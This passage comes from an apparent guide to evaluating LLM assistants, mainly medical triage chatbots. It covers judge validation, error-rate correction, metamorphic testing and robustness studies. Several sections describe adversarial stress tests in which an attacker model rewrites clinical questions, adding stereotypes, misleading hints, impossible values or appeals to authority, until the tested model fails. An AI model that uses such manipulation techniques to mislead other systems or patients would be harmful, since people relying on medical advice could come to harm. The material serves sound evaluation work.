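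Averaging can hide an omission there too. The driver with the blaring headlights mentioned five things: temperature, climate control, seat heating, windows and headlights. An answer that got four of them right would score 0.8 on a plain average and pass. A tester who regards any missed action as a failure should require every part to be right. This matters even more for triage, where a kind and clear reply with the wrong urgency should not pass because its average is high.

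### Checking the judge against people

To validate the judge, Sorokin and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones. For the safety tests, they used 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from an existing labelled collection. For the assistants, they generated request-and-reply pairs of varying quality, and ten people at BMW rated 30 of them, giving 300 annotations.

They first measured how well the raters agreed with each other, using *Fleiss' kappa*. Raters who guess will sometimes agree by luck, so kappa subtracts that share:

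kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three language models sorted marking criteria into types and agreed 80% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa was (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.43. The BMW raters also reached 0.43 on directness, 0.62 on relevance and 0.69 on offering a next step. Because the raters disagreed this much on directness, no judge could closely match all of them on it.

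Sorokin and colleagues then compared the judge with the majority vote, using F1, which is calculated from the detection rate and *precision*, the share of flagged answers that really are failures:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

GPT-4o-mini, the chosen judge, scored 0.79 on safety, 0.71 on navigation and 0.96 on car control. GPT-4o did slightly better on navigation, at 0.73, but was slower and cost more.

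Two judges can have the same F1 score even though one mostly raises false alarms and the other mostly misses failures. Suppose half the answers in a validation set are failures. A judge that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 64% of the good answers has an F1 of 0.71, and so does a judge that catches 60% of the failures and wrongly flags 9% of the good answers.

F1 also depends on how common failures are. A judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has an F1 of 0.92 when half the answers are bad, but 0.41 when 2% are. Validation sets usually contain many bad answers so that there is something to detect, so a good F1 on such a set can overstate how well the judge will do in a campaign where failures are rare. It is more useful to report detection and false-alarm rates separately.

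### Why most flags can be false

Let *a* be the true failure rate, *d* the judge's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The judge correctly flags a share *d* of the failures, which are a share *a* of all answers. It also wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. Adding the two gives the failure rate it reports:

observed rate = d × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose the triage assistant fails 2% of 10,000 tests, and the judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 180 of the 200 bad answers and 490 of the 9,800 acceptable ones. The reported failure rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are real failures. If the developers fixed every fault, the reported failure rate would still be 5%.

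MagicSchool had a more extreme version of this problem. Rohlfs and colleagues checked 4,002 flags that 21 automated evaluators raised on 2,482 test cases, and only 24 were real failures. They then changed most evaluators to count an answer as a failure only if the judge fails it on every run of several. They also chose the judge model separately for each evaluator and rewrote many rubrics so that debatable or minor faults pass. Afterwards, 43 of 88 flags were real failures.

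The more lenient judges also caught every failure in a separate set of 570 blatant ones, kept to check that they still caught such cases. This is reassuring only about blatant failures, and the smallest group had just 12 cases, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Repeating the judgment also doesn't remove mistakes that a judge makes every time. For clinical advice, the rule that debatable faults pass could hide the cases that a doctor would want to see.

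### Correcting the estimate

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

a = (observed rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

In the example, (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) gives back 0.02. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

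The error rates have to come from answers that both people and the judge have marked. The judge's flags on the answers that people call bad give *d*, and its flags on those they call acceptable give *f*. Both are estimates, so the confidence interval has to include their uncertainty as well as that of the tests. In simulations with 1,000 tests and 200 labelled answers, Lee and colleagues found that intervals from uncorrected scores almost never contained the true rate, while their corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the margin on either side of the estimate is:

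1.96 × √[r(1 − r)/n + a²d(1 − d)/b + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/g] ÷ (d − f)

Here *r* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tests, and *b* and *g* are the numbers of bad and acceptable answers that people have labelled. When failures are rare, the last term under the root dominates, because a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to nearly every answer. If the true false-alarm rate in the example were 6% instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.8% instead of 2%.

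With 10,000 tests and 200 labels, half bad and half acceptable, the margin is 5 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 0 to 7%. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels more efficiently, which here means about ten acceptable answers for every bad one. This split reduces the margin to 3.7 points, and 2,000 labels divided the same way would reduce it to 1.3.

But people could reach the same 1.3 points without the judge by marking about 450 randomly chosen answers. Lee and colleagues found that a judge helps most when about half the answers are good, and that it has to be accurate to help. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. For a system that rarely fails, a judge is more useful for finding failures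 than for measuring how often they occur. In the example, 27% of flagged answers are real failures, compared with 2% of all answers.

The correction can also fail completely when *d* − *f* is small, because it divides by this difference, which magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the difference first. For one judge marking one model's answers to biology questions, it was only 0.094, and its confidence interval included zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems it marks, so rates measured on one system may not apply to another.

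Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, starts from the failure rate that people find in a random sample of the tests. It then adjusts that rate by comparing how often the judge flags tests in the sample with how often it does so in the whole campaign. A refined version gives a weak judge less influence, and Fiedler found that it performed better than Rogan–Gladen when judges were poor. However, Lee and colleagues show that the basic method is biased if the failure rate differs between the labelled sample and the campaign, whereas Rogan–Gladen remains valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

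### When raters have good reason to disagree

All these corrections assume that each answer has a true label. Lee and colleagues say they treat human disagreement as absent or already resolved. A majority vote on the advice to the woman with back pain would produce a label but leave open whether the advice was a failure.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 marked cases in HealthBench, a large collection of health conversations with physicians' marks. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about those in between. Differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer test cases should therefore help, but only a little, because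 missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

Disagreement among human raters also makes AI judges harder to assess. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three sets of human ratings of software documentation and code. In one set, six people had rated programmers' notes about their changes, and they disagreed substantially on nearly half of the notes. Studies usually combine such ratings into one label and measure how closely the judge matches it. The paper measured how closely a person would match by comparing each rater with the median of the others. The best judges from the original studies fell short of that human standard overall, and three newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were not consistently better.

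On the most disputed items, judges sometimes seemed to do better than people, partly because of how the items were chosen. When items are selected because the raters disagreed, each rater will match the others badly on them, but a judge that played no part in the selection isn't put at the same disadvantage. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place for one set, that person showed the same apparent advantage.

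*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters mark every verdict that would be reasonable, instead of choosing one. Suppose five clinicians and a judge all think that the advice to the woman could reasonably pass or fail. If they had to choose, the clinicians might all say "fail" out of caution and the judge might say "pass". They would appear to disagree completely, although they hold the same view. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges selected using forced verdicts performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using ratings that allowed more than one verdict.

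Someone still has to decide how many raters must object before an answer counts as a failure. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, treats this cutoff as a matter of policy. If three clinicians in five object to the advice, it fails at a cutoff of one half and passes at three quarters. A hospital might choose a low cutoff where waiting could be fatal and a higher one for minor complaints. Reporting the failure rate at more than one cutoff shows readers how much of it depends on disputed answers.

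## Changing a clinical case and comparing the answers

*Metamorphic testing* can expose a failure even when nobody has established the correct answer to any single test. The tester changes an input in a known way, runs the system on both versions and checks whether the two outputs satisfy a rule, called a *metamorphic relation*, about how they should compare. For example, an angle and 180 degrees minus that angle always have the same sine. If a program returns 0.50 for 30 degrees and 0.48 for 150 degrees, the tester can tell that at least one output is wrong without looking up either sine.

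The method suits medical advice because clinicians who disagree about a case can still agree on how a change to the case should affect the advice. Some would let the woman with burning and back pain wait a few days and others would want her seen today, but none would make the advice less urgent if she also had a fever.

### An irrelevant detail and a new danger sign

Suppose the assistant tells the woman to see a doctor within a few days. The tester adds "My brother is visiting next month" to her message and sends it again. The visit is unrelated to her symptoms, so the urgency should stay the same. If the assistant now tells her to manage at home, it has broken the relation.

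Next, the tester replaces "I have no fever" with "My temperature is 39.2°C and I can't stop shivering". Fever makes a kidney infection more likely, so the advice should become more urgent. If the assistant repeats "within a few days", it has failed. The tester can detect this failure without deciding whether "within a few days" was right for the original message.

If the assistant had already told her to be seen today, the same advice could still be right after the tester adds the fever. Requiring more urgent advice every time would therefore produce a false failure, but only checking that the advice doesn't become less urgent would pass an assistant that ignores fevers altogether. The tester can avoid both problems by requiring more urgent advice only when the first answer was not urgent enough for someone with that danger sign.

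| Change to the message | Advice before | Advice after | Urgency should | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother's visit | Within a few days | Within a few days | Stay the same | Pass |
| Brother's visit | Within a few days | Manage at home | Stay the same | Fail |
| High fever and shivering | Within a few days | Be seen today | Rise | Pass |
| High fever and shivering | Within a few days | Within a few days | Rise | Fail |
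| High fever and shivering | Be seen today | Be seen today | Not fall | Pass |
| Brother's visit, added to the man's message about chest pain | Within a few days | Within a few days | Stay the same | Pass |

The comparison has to ignore the wording of the replies, which nearly always changes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) write the rule that irrelevant changes should not affect the answer as g(f(d)) = g(f(d′)). Here *d* is the original message, *d′* is the altered one, *f* is the model, and *g* picks out the part of the reply that matters, such as the level of urgency. In practice, *g* is often another language model, which can misread a reply.

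The last row of the table shows the method's first weakness. The man with chest pain needs an ambulance, but the assistant passes the test because it gives him the same dangerous advice both times.

The other weakness is that a change may matter more than the tester thinks. Suppose the tester had added "I'm writing this on the bus to work" to the woman's message. A nurse could reasonably take that as a sign that she is well enough to travel, so slightly calmer advice might be sensible.

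### How often the answer changes by itself

An answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the edit. If the assistant gives the man with chest pain bad advice three times in ten, two runs of the identical message will get different verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A tester who had moved a comma between the runs might wrongly attribute the difference to the comma. The tester therefore also has to repeat the original message to see how often the verdict changes without an edit, and count only the changes beyond that rate.

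*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to bring fuzzing to medicine, dealt with this problem. It started from 1,181 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and tested seven models, all now old. GPT-4, the attacker, was given the correct option and added patient details, such as income, background or habits, that might lure the tested model to a wrong option by appealing to stereotypes. These details were not supposed to change which option was correct. After a failed attempt, the attacker used the tested model's reasoning and its confidence in each option to try again, up to five times. After five attempts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about as well as human candidates.

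One successful attack concerned a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease. The attacker added details including that he often visited hospital for minor ailments and that his parents believed in herbal remedies. To check whether these details had caused the model's error, Ness and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 control versions with the same grammar and length but harmless content, such as that the boy rarely visited hospital and his parents believed in modern medicine. They then counted how many controls changed the model's probability of answering correctly by at least as much as the attack had. None did in the boy's case, but between 10% and 63% did in the other cases that doctors on the team had picked out as interesting. Chance or the mere presence of extra words could therefore explain most of the successful attacks the doctors picked.

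Gourabathina and colleagues used a simpler control. They sampled answers to the original messages again, measured how often the advice changed, and subtracted that rate from the rate they saw after altering the messages. The messages were 61 synthetic cancer cases, each pairing a patient summary generated by GPT-4 with a question, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They left out conditions that affect only one sex. The nine alterations, which were meant to leave the clinical facts unchanged, swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone hesitant or dramatic, turned full stops into exclamation marks, added typing errors or stray spaces, or put the whole text in capitals or lower case.

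The researchers gave every version to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, and collected three replies each time. A small model then read each reply and answered three yes-or-no questions about it, including whether the reply advised the patient to manage at home. On that question, altered wording changed the answer about 7 percentage points more often than repeating the same wording did. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 13 points. In the published example, a cancer patient asks about a rash, and the dramatic language consists of little more than "Oh god", an exclamation mark and a "really".

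Altering the cases shifted the models' answers towards less care. Across the nine alterations, the models switched to recommending self-care about 5 percentage points more often than when the same question was repeated unchanged. In about 4 percentage points' worth of cases, the switch was wrong when judged against a clinician's answer. Clinicians' answers were available for 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit posts. Overall accuracy did not change, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift.

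The same team also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases, some of them presented as conversations with a simulated patient. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points for every alteration in every format. Oddly, capital letters, stray spaces and a swapped gender all lowered it by about the same amount. The alterations themselves may explain this, but so could a difference in how the original and altered cases were run.

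Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put each of six descriptions of race and sex before each of 150 exam questions and gave the resulting prompts to six models. They compared each answer with a single answer to the plain question and found a difference in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). This rate is harder to interpret because the study had no control and ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, so some of those answers would have changed even without the descriptions.

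The study's rates for individual models range from 16% to 59% and average 36%. The study made the same number of comparisons for every model, so the overall rate should also be 36%, but it is reported as 20.3%. The individual rates may be the share of questions on which at least one of the six descriptions changed the answer, but Purkayastha and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Typing errors, missing words and everyday language

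In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found that models often performed well on imperfect text, in contrast to the MIT team's results on typing errors. They added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike ("disease" with "decease"), or removed words, each at three levels. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller medical language model, on naming the emotion in a tweet, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering questions about medical notes.

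A condition, such as one model doing one task with one level of typing errors, counted as stable if its score fell by less than 5%. Of 270 conditions, 113 were stable and 38 improved, while 104 got moderately worse and 15 lost more than half their score. Removing words did the most harm. In a breakdown of 72 conditions, scores fell noticeably in 16 of the 24 with missing words, compared with 9 of the 24 with typing errors and 7 of the 24 with sound-alikes.

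The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Joshi and colleagues compared average scores, which can stay the same while many answers change. If 50 answers go from right to wrong and 50 go from wrong to right, the average doesn't change, but 100 patients would have received different answers. Their tasks also didn't involve advising anyone what to do.

A model can score higher on damaged text without understanding it better. One abstract in the study was about gallbladder cancer, and its official label was "digestive system disease". The model called it a neoplasm, the medical term for a tumour, which counted as wrong. When the researchers garbled words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", they removed the information that had made this answer reasonable. The model then gave the official label, and its score went up.

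Removing words may also fail to preserve a text's meaning. Joshi and colleagues removed nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which include "not". At the highest level, they aimed to remove half the words in a text. A patient who leaves out half of what she meant to write has asked a different question, and the best response may be to ask her for more information instead of repeating the original answer.

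Rephrasing a case in everyday language keeps more of the meaning. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) includes 40 such cases in a set of 240. In the plain version of one case, the patient lists sudden chest pain, a scraped knee and hair loss, and the model has to pick the most urgent. In the chatty version, the patient worries at length about going bald, mentions the knee, says in passing that his chest "suddenly stabbed with pain just now", and asks for something to make his hair grow.

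GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max each got 39 of the 40 plain cases right and reversed only two of those answers in the chatty versions. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reversed eight of its 38 correct answers. Large models of late 2025 could evidently usually find a danger sign in a rambling message, at least when they were told to look for one.

The other cases in the set added 30 to 50% irrelevant material, added strong emotion or a contradiction, scrambled the order of events, or changed the patient description. When Shen and colleagues scored how well the models picked out the clinical facts, GPT-5's score fell by 39% in the emotional versions, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 40%. A relation that works for one model, or a change that is harmless to it, therefore needs to be tested again on another model.

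### A steady answer can be a wrong one

Shen and colleagues measured stability with a *flip rate*, the share of cases a model got right in the plain version and then got wrong in the altered one. Cases it got wrong in the plain version don't count, even if the alteration led it to the right answer.

Their contradiction cases, in which a patient's own account conflicts with other evidence, show how much this leaves out. One patient insists that his diabetes is perfectly controlled but describes blurred vision, itching and waking up hungry at night. The model should notice the conflict. In this published example, the plain version already contains the contradiction, and the altered version mainly hides it in conversation. The table gives the results for five of the seven models on 40 such cases.

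| Model | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | Flip rate | Right in altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6% | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 36 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 27% | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 27% | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B with extra medical training | 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 20 |

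GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B have the same flip rate, but Qwen3-8B got both the plain and altered versions wrong in five cases, compared with only two for GPT-5. DeepSeek did better on the altered cases than on the plain ones, a difference the flip rate doesn't measure. Extra medical training made Qwen3-8B less stable and less accurate, although this was one training run on one small model.

The compressed Qwen model had the lowest flip rate in the table, but on a different set of cases it was poor at picking out the clinical facts from a noisy story. (Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.) Shen and colleagues argue that the model looked stable only because it took in too little for the changes to affect its answers. They compare it to a failing liver that gives normal blood tests because few cells are left to leak enzymes.

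The argument is sound in general, since a system that told every patient to see a doctor within a few days would have a flip rate of zero. But it doesn't fit the compressed Qwen very well, because that model got 37 of the 40 altered contradiction cases right. Its low flip rate accurately reflected how it handled those cases and didn't measure a separate skill.

The score for that skill multiplies the share of facts found by the share of reported facts that were correct, then divides by a figure that grows with the length of the reply. Under this formula, no reply of nine or more tokens could score above 1, but the published averages go above 6. The description must be missing some scaling, so the scores are better for ranking models than for judging any one of them.

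For these reasons, a consistency test needs to be accompanied by at least some cases with known answers. The tester can then separate consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones, as in the four middle columns of the table.

### Changes that call for a different answer

If a test checks only that the advice stays the same, a system can pass by ignoring its input. Adding a danger sign to the case avoids this, but the change must alter the correct answer, and language models are unreliable at finding such changes.

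Purkayastha and colleagues asked each of their six models to make the smallest realistic change to an exam case that would turn a particular wrong option into the right one, and then to answer the changed case. One case was about the first dose of the blood thinner heparin for a man weighing 50 kg. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, changed his weight to 100 kg and correctly raised its answer from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

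Only 228 of 900 attempts to change a case so that its correct answer also changed were successful. MedGemma succeeded in 63% of cases, and no other model succeeded in more than 25%. A version of DeepSeek R1 answered 82% of the original questions correctly but made a valid change in only 10%. The most common fault, in 385 of the 672 failures, was a change that did not alter the correct answer. For example, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with an inflamed bowel from male to female, which did not affect the finding the question asked about. If a model had written that change as a danger-sign test, a system that correctly kept its answer would have failed. Language models also judged whether the changes were plausible, so the 228 successes are provisional.

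Planting a falsehood in a case should also change the model's answer. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) replaced a normal measurement with an impossible one, such as a body temperature of 48°C, and added an answer option stating that the text contained false information. A model failed if it still chose the original diagnosis. The change often made models fail, both on exam questions and on more realistic requests. Similarly, the larger models Golsefid tested rarely noticed that a mathematics problem had become impossible.

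Falsehoods in medical records can be much harder to notice than an impossible temperature. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which Omar and colleagues sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. They used real hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios that clinicians had approved. The models' safeguards could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones when familiar clinical language surrounded them. The metamorphic relation here is that a model should resist a false recommendation as strongly in a discharge note as in a social media post. A false recommendation is more worrying in a discharge note because doctors and patients have little reason to doubt what a hospital wrote.

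### When the "irrelevant" change matters

Relations that expect the same answer are most problematic when the test changes the patient's description. One of Gourabathina and colleagues' Reddit cases describes a 21-year-old woman who has had her first seizure, and their method changes the patient to a man. The symptoms stay the same, but a doctor would want to consider pregnancy after a young woman's first seizure, so different advice for the man is not necessarily a sign of bias.

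Shen and colleagues' published example of a demographic change alters far more than the patient's demographics. The first patient is a 45-year-old male engineer with a crushing feeling in his chest that lasts ten minutes. The second is a 68-year-old female cleaner who mostly complains of itchy feet, mentions that her chest "felt a bit tight just now", and asks the doctor to look at her feet first. Her age raises her risk of heart disease, and she doesn't say how long the tightness lasted. Shen and colleagues counted a model as biased on a pair if the share of facts it found differed by more than 0.2 between the two cases. A model could exceed that limit because the second message contains fewer of the facts.

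The patient descriptions that Purkayastha and colleagues added contradicted some of the cases. Where a question didn't open with a patient's age in the expected form, their program assumed 45 years. One altered case therefore had a garbled sentence that introduced both a 45-year-old white man and the real patient, a 25-year-old woman. MedGemma changed its answer for four of the six descriptions added to this case, and an automated judge found stereotypes in two of its explanations. The confused text is at least as likely to have caused these results as the race or sex in the descriptions. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and call the results a stress test that does not isolate the effect of race or sex.

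Automatic validity checks can catch some of these errors, but a clinician is better able to notice that a detail matters medically. Few of the studies had clinicians check the altered cases systematically.

| Study | Who checked the altered cases | Problem the study reports or its examples contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ness and colleagues | Doctors on the team reviewed ten successful attacks and chose four | The boy's added family history was real evidence for a different blood disorder |
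| Gourabathina and colleagues | The team, by hand | A record with the patient's gender "removed" describes a woman as "male" |
| Pan and colleagues | Two outside doctors judged 100 cases for each of several types of change | Some added answer options were ambiguous |
| Joshi and colleagues | Nobody, as far as the study reports | Removed words could change the question |
| Shen and colleagues | Senior doctors at one institution wrote the cases | The demographic pair also differs in symptoms |
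| Purkayastha and colleagues | No clinicians | The added description contradicts the case |

Pan and colleagues' check is the most informative because it gives the percentage of tests that were valid. The two doctors judged 97% of the impossible measurements valid and 96% of the questions that reversed what was being asked, but only 86% of the sets of extra answer options. If 14% of tests of some type are invalid, a model can fail up to 14% of them without making a mistake. Invalid tests could then account for most of a measured failure rate of 20%, but only a small part of a rate of 90%.

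However, they defined a valid case as one that still had a definite correct answer. A case can meet that definition even if no patient or doctor would ever write it.

### Attacks and routine use

Pan and colleagues designed their main test to make models fail. For each of 16 models, they took 100 questions the model had answered correctly and had another model, the attacker, alter them over up to five rounds. The attacker could replace the correct option with "None of the options are correct", ask which treatments are *not* the best, add more options, insert an irrelevant story, add misleading hints, or change a measurement to an impossible value. It had access to the tested model's earlier answers, could combine several changes, and stopped at the first wrong answer.

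The median model failed on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most resistant and failed on 69%. A question counted as failed if any of up to five attacks succeeded, so a single attack may succeed much less often than these figures suggest. For example, five independent attacks with a 43% chance of success each would break 94% of the questions. The questions also include some that the model first got right by luck and would get wrong on a second try without any attack.

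Reversing the question was the most effective change and caused a failure 60% of the time on average. The model had to list every option that was not the best treatment, and leaving one out counted as a failure. People would probably find the reversed question harder too.

A second test, closer to real use, used 192 open-ended health requests from HealthBench, along with doctors' marking criteria. For each request, the attacker chose a criterion that the model had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and altered the request to make the model fail it. The six best models failed 76% of the time on average. The attacker had only one attempt per request, so repeated attempts can't explain the result, though it could still choose the weakest point.

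Many tests of this kind are unlike routine use. Patients don't ask which treatments are not the best, and a doctor who reads that 94% of correct answers failed may wonder how many of her own patients would trigger such a failure. In the scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) surveyed existing research on whether such tests are clinically plausible. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* argues that robustness in medicine has to include ordinary changes in wording, order, tone and urgency, as well as attacks.

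The objection rules out reading an attack's success rate as the rate that patients would meet, because the attacker picks inputs that cause failures.

Pan and colleagues defend attacks by ranking their changes by plausibility. They rate typing errors and misinformed patients as highly plausible, an overload of information as less so, and logical puzzles such as reversed questions as the least plausible. They argue that even the puzzles are useful, because a model that fails them has memorised patterns from exam questions without understanding the medicine. That conclusion is too strong, because a model might know the right treatment and still make a mistake when it has to list all the other options, as a tired doctor might. Giving the altered questions to doctors would help to distinguish the two explanations.

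A better argument for attacks is that some dangerous messages are rare. In the invented assistant, the fault with blood thinners and head injuries affects 5 of every 10,000 messages. A random sample of 500 messages has only a 22% chance of including at least one of these, but a service that handles a million messages a year would give bad advice to about 500 people. An attacker that systematically pairs injuries with medicines could find the fault in a few dozen tests. Although the search would be adversarial, the message it found would be an ordinary one, such as "I hit my head this morning and I take warfarin."

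Some pressures that look like attacks also occur in clinics, where referral letters mention what a senior colleague thinks and patients report what happened to a friend. In another part of their study, Pan and colleagues added one sentence to a clinical note without changing the symptoms. The sentence appealed to authority, a recent case, what colleagues believe or a similar influence. They counted a failure whenever the model moved from its first recommendation towards the suggested bias, which happened in 81% of cases. Changes to the patient's identity, language or emotional tone each had an effect in about 24% of cases. The attacker again picked the version most likely to work, so neither figure is the rate to expect in everyday use.

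Testers can use attacks to find a weakness and ordinary messages to measure it in the same campaign. Suppose an attack reveals that the assistant becomes less cautious when a patient adds that a friend had the same pain and was fine. The tester can collect the ways real patients say this, have clinicians confirm that the remark shouldn't change the advice, and add it to a representative sample of messages. The tester can then run the messages repeatedly with and without the remark to measure how much harm it does, and use records of real messages to estimate how often patients make it.

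## What counts as a failure in clinical advice

Evaluators usually grade a triage reply by assigning it a level on an urgency scale and comparing that level with the one clinicians think the case needs. Mismatches count as errors, but the number of errors depends on how evaluators interpret the reply and who set the standard. A reply with the right urgency can still be unsafe.

### Turning a paragraph into an urgency level

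Scales differ in how finely they divide urgency. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, used three levels (emergency, non-emergency and self-care), so "see a doctor today" and "see a doctor this week" count as the same answer. The respiratory study *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used five levels, which separate same-day care from care within 24 to 72 hours. Harada sorted replies into ten actions, from watching and waiting to calling an ambulance. Those actions describe what people commonly do and aren't strictly ordered by severity, so one action isn't always more urgent than another.

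A reply is easy to place on the scale when the system has to state a level. Kopka and Feufel gave ten ChatGPT models 45 descriptions written by real patients and ran each case ten times with each of three prompts, which produced 13,500 answers. The prompts asked for one of the three labels in a fixed format, and a program searched each answer for it. The program found no clear label in 61 answers (0.5%), so the researchers coded those by hand. These answers were too few to affect the overall accuracy much.

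Conditional advice is the main difficulty with free-text replies. Suppose the assistant tells the woman with burning and back pain to see a doctor within a few days, or today if she has a fever. In the respiratory study, reviewers coded the level that the reply linked to the symptoms in the question and ignored conditions that didn't apply. The woman said she had no fever, so the reply would count as "within a few days". If she hadn't mentioned her temperature, it would be unclear how to apply the rule. The reviewers put replies that gave no timing in a separate category.

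### Setting the standard

A panel of clinicians usually sets the level a case needs. For the respiratory study, five clinicians wrote a standard for each of 150 questions before any model answered. Each standard covered the essential content, the warning signs, the errors that could cause harm and the acceptable range of urgency. The team dropped 12 of the 228 candidate questions because they had too little clinical information, and another 10 because it couldn't establish a stable standard for them.

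Dropping disputed questions makes the marking more reliable, but a real assistant still has to answer them. The alternative is to keep them and accept two neighbouring levels of urgency. In the woman's case, both "be seen today" and "within a few days" would then be acceptable, and only advice outside that range would count as an error.

### Why the two directions need separate counts

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbers its four triage levels from 1 to 4 and subtracts the correct level from the recommended one, so a negative result means under-triage and a positive one means over-triage. If a chatbot places one emergency a level too low and one minor complaint a level too high, its average error is zero, even though the first patient may be in danger and the second only has an unnecessary appointment.

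Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a system's wrong advice was too urgent or not urgent enough, and a useless system can score well on it. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, point out that a system sending every patient to the emergency department would score 50% on their cases. It would miss no emergencies but send every other patient there needlessly. Of Kopka and Feufel's 45 cases, 30 needed a non-emergency appointment, so a system that always advised one would score 67% and miss both emergencies. The ten models tested averaged 63.3% with the basic prompt.

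Across all three prompts, 88% of those models' errors were advice to seek more urgent care than the patient needed. With the basic prompt, they advised self-care in only 13.4% of the answers where it was appropriate. With the same prompt, they recognised the emergency in all 200 answers about emergency cases, but those answers concern only two patients, so Kopka and Feufel warn against drawing any conclusion about safety.

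*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports three rates: urgent cases given too little care, non-urgent cases told to stay at home, and cases given too much care. The first two are both under-triage, but one can do far more harm than the other.

### Same accuracy, different harm

Two of the six systems that Cai and colleagues tested show what a single accuracy figure can conceal. They gave each system 50 cases three times, in Chinese, and two urologists placed the free-text replies on a three-level scale. Kimi and AQ, a health assistant, were each right in 133 of 150 answers, or 88.67%. To compare the harm from their errors, an evaluator can give each type of error a weight and add them up:

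expected harm per answer = sum of (share of answers with each error × weight of that error)

The weights in the table are invented. They treat a missed emergency as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

| Result | Kimi | AQ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 133 | 133 | 0 |
| Emergency not sent to the emergency department | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Other under-triage | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Over-triage | 8 | 13 | 1 |
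| **Total harm** | **148** | **33** | |

Dividing by 150 gives an expected harm of 0.99 per answer for Kimi and 0.22 for AQ. Kimi's figure is 4.5 times as high, but most of the gap comes from one answer, which could easily turn out differently if the test were repeated.

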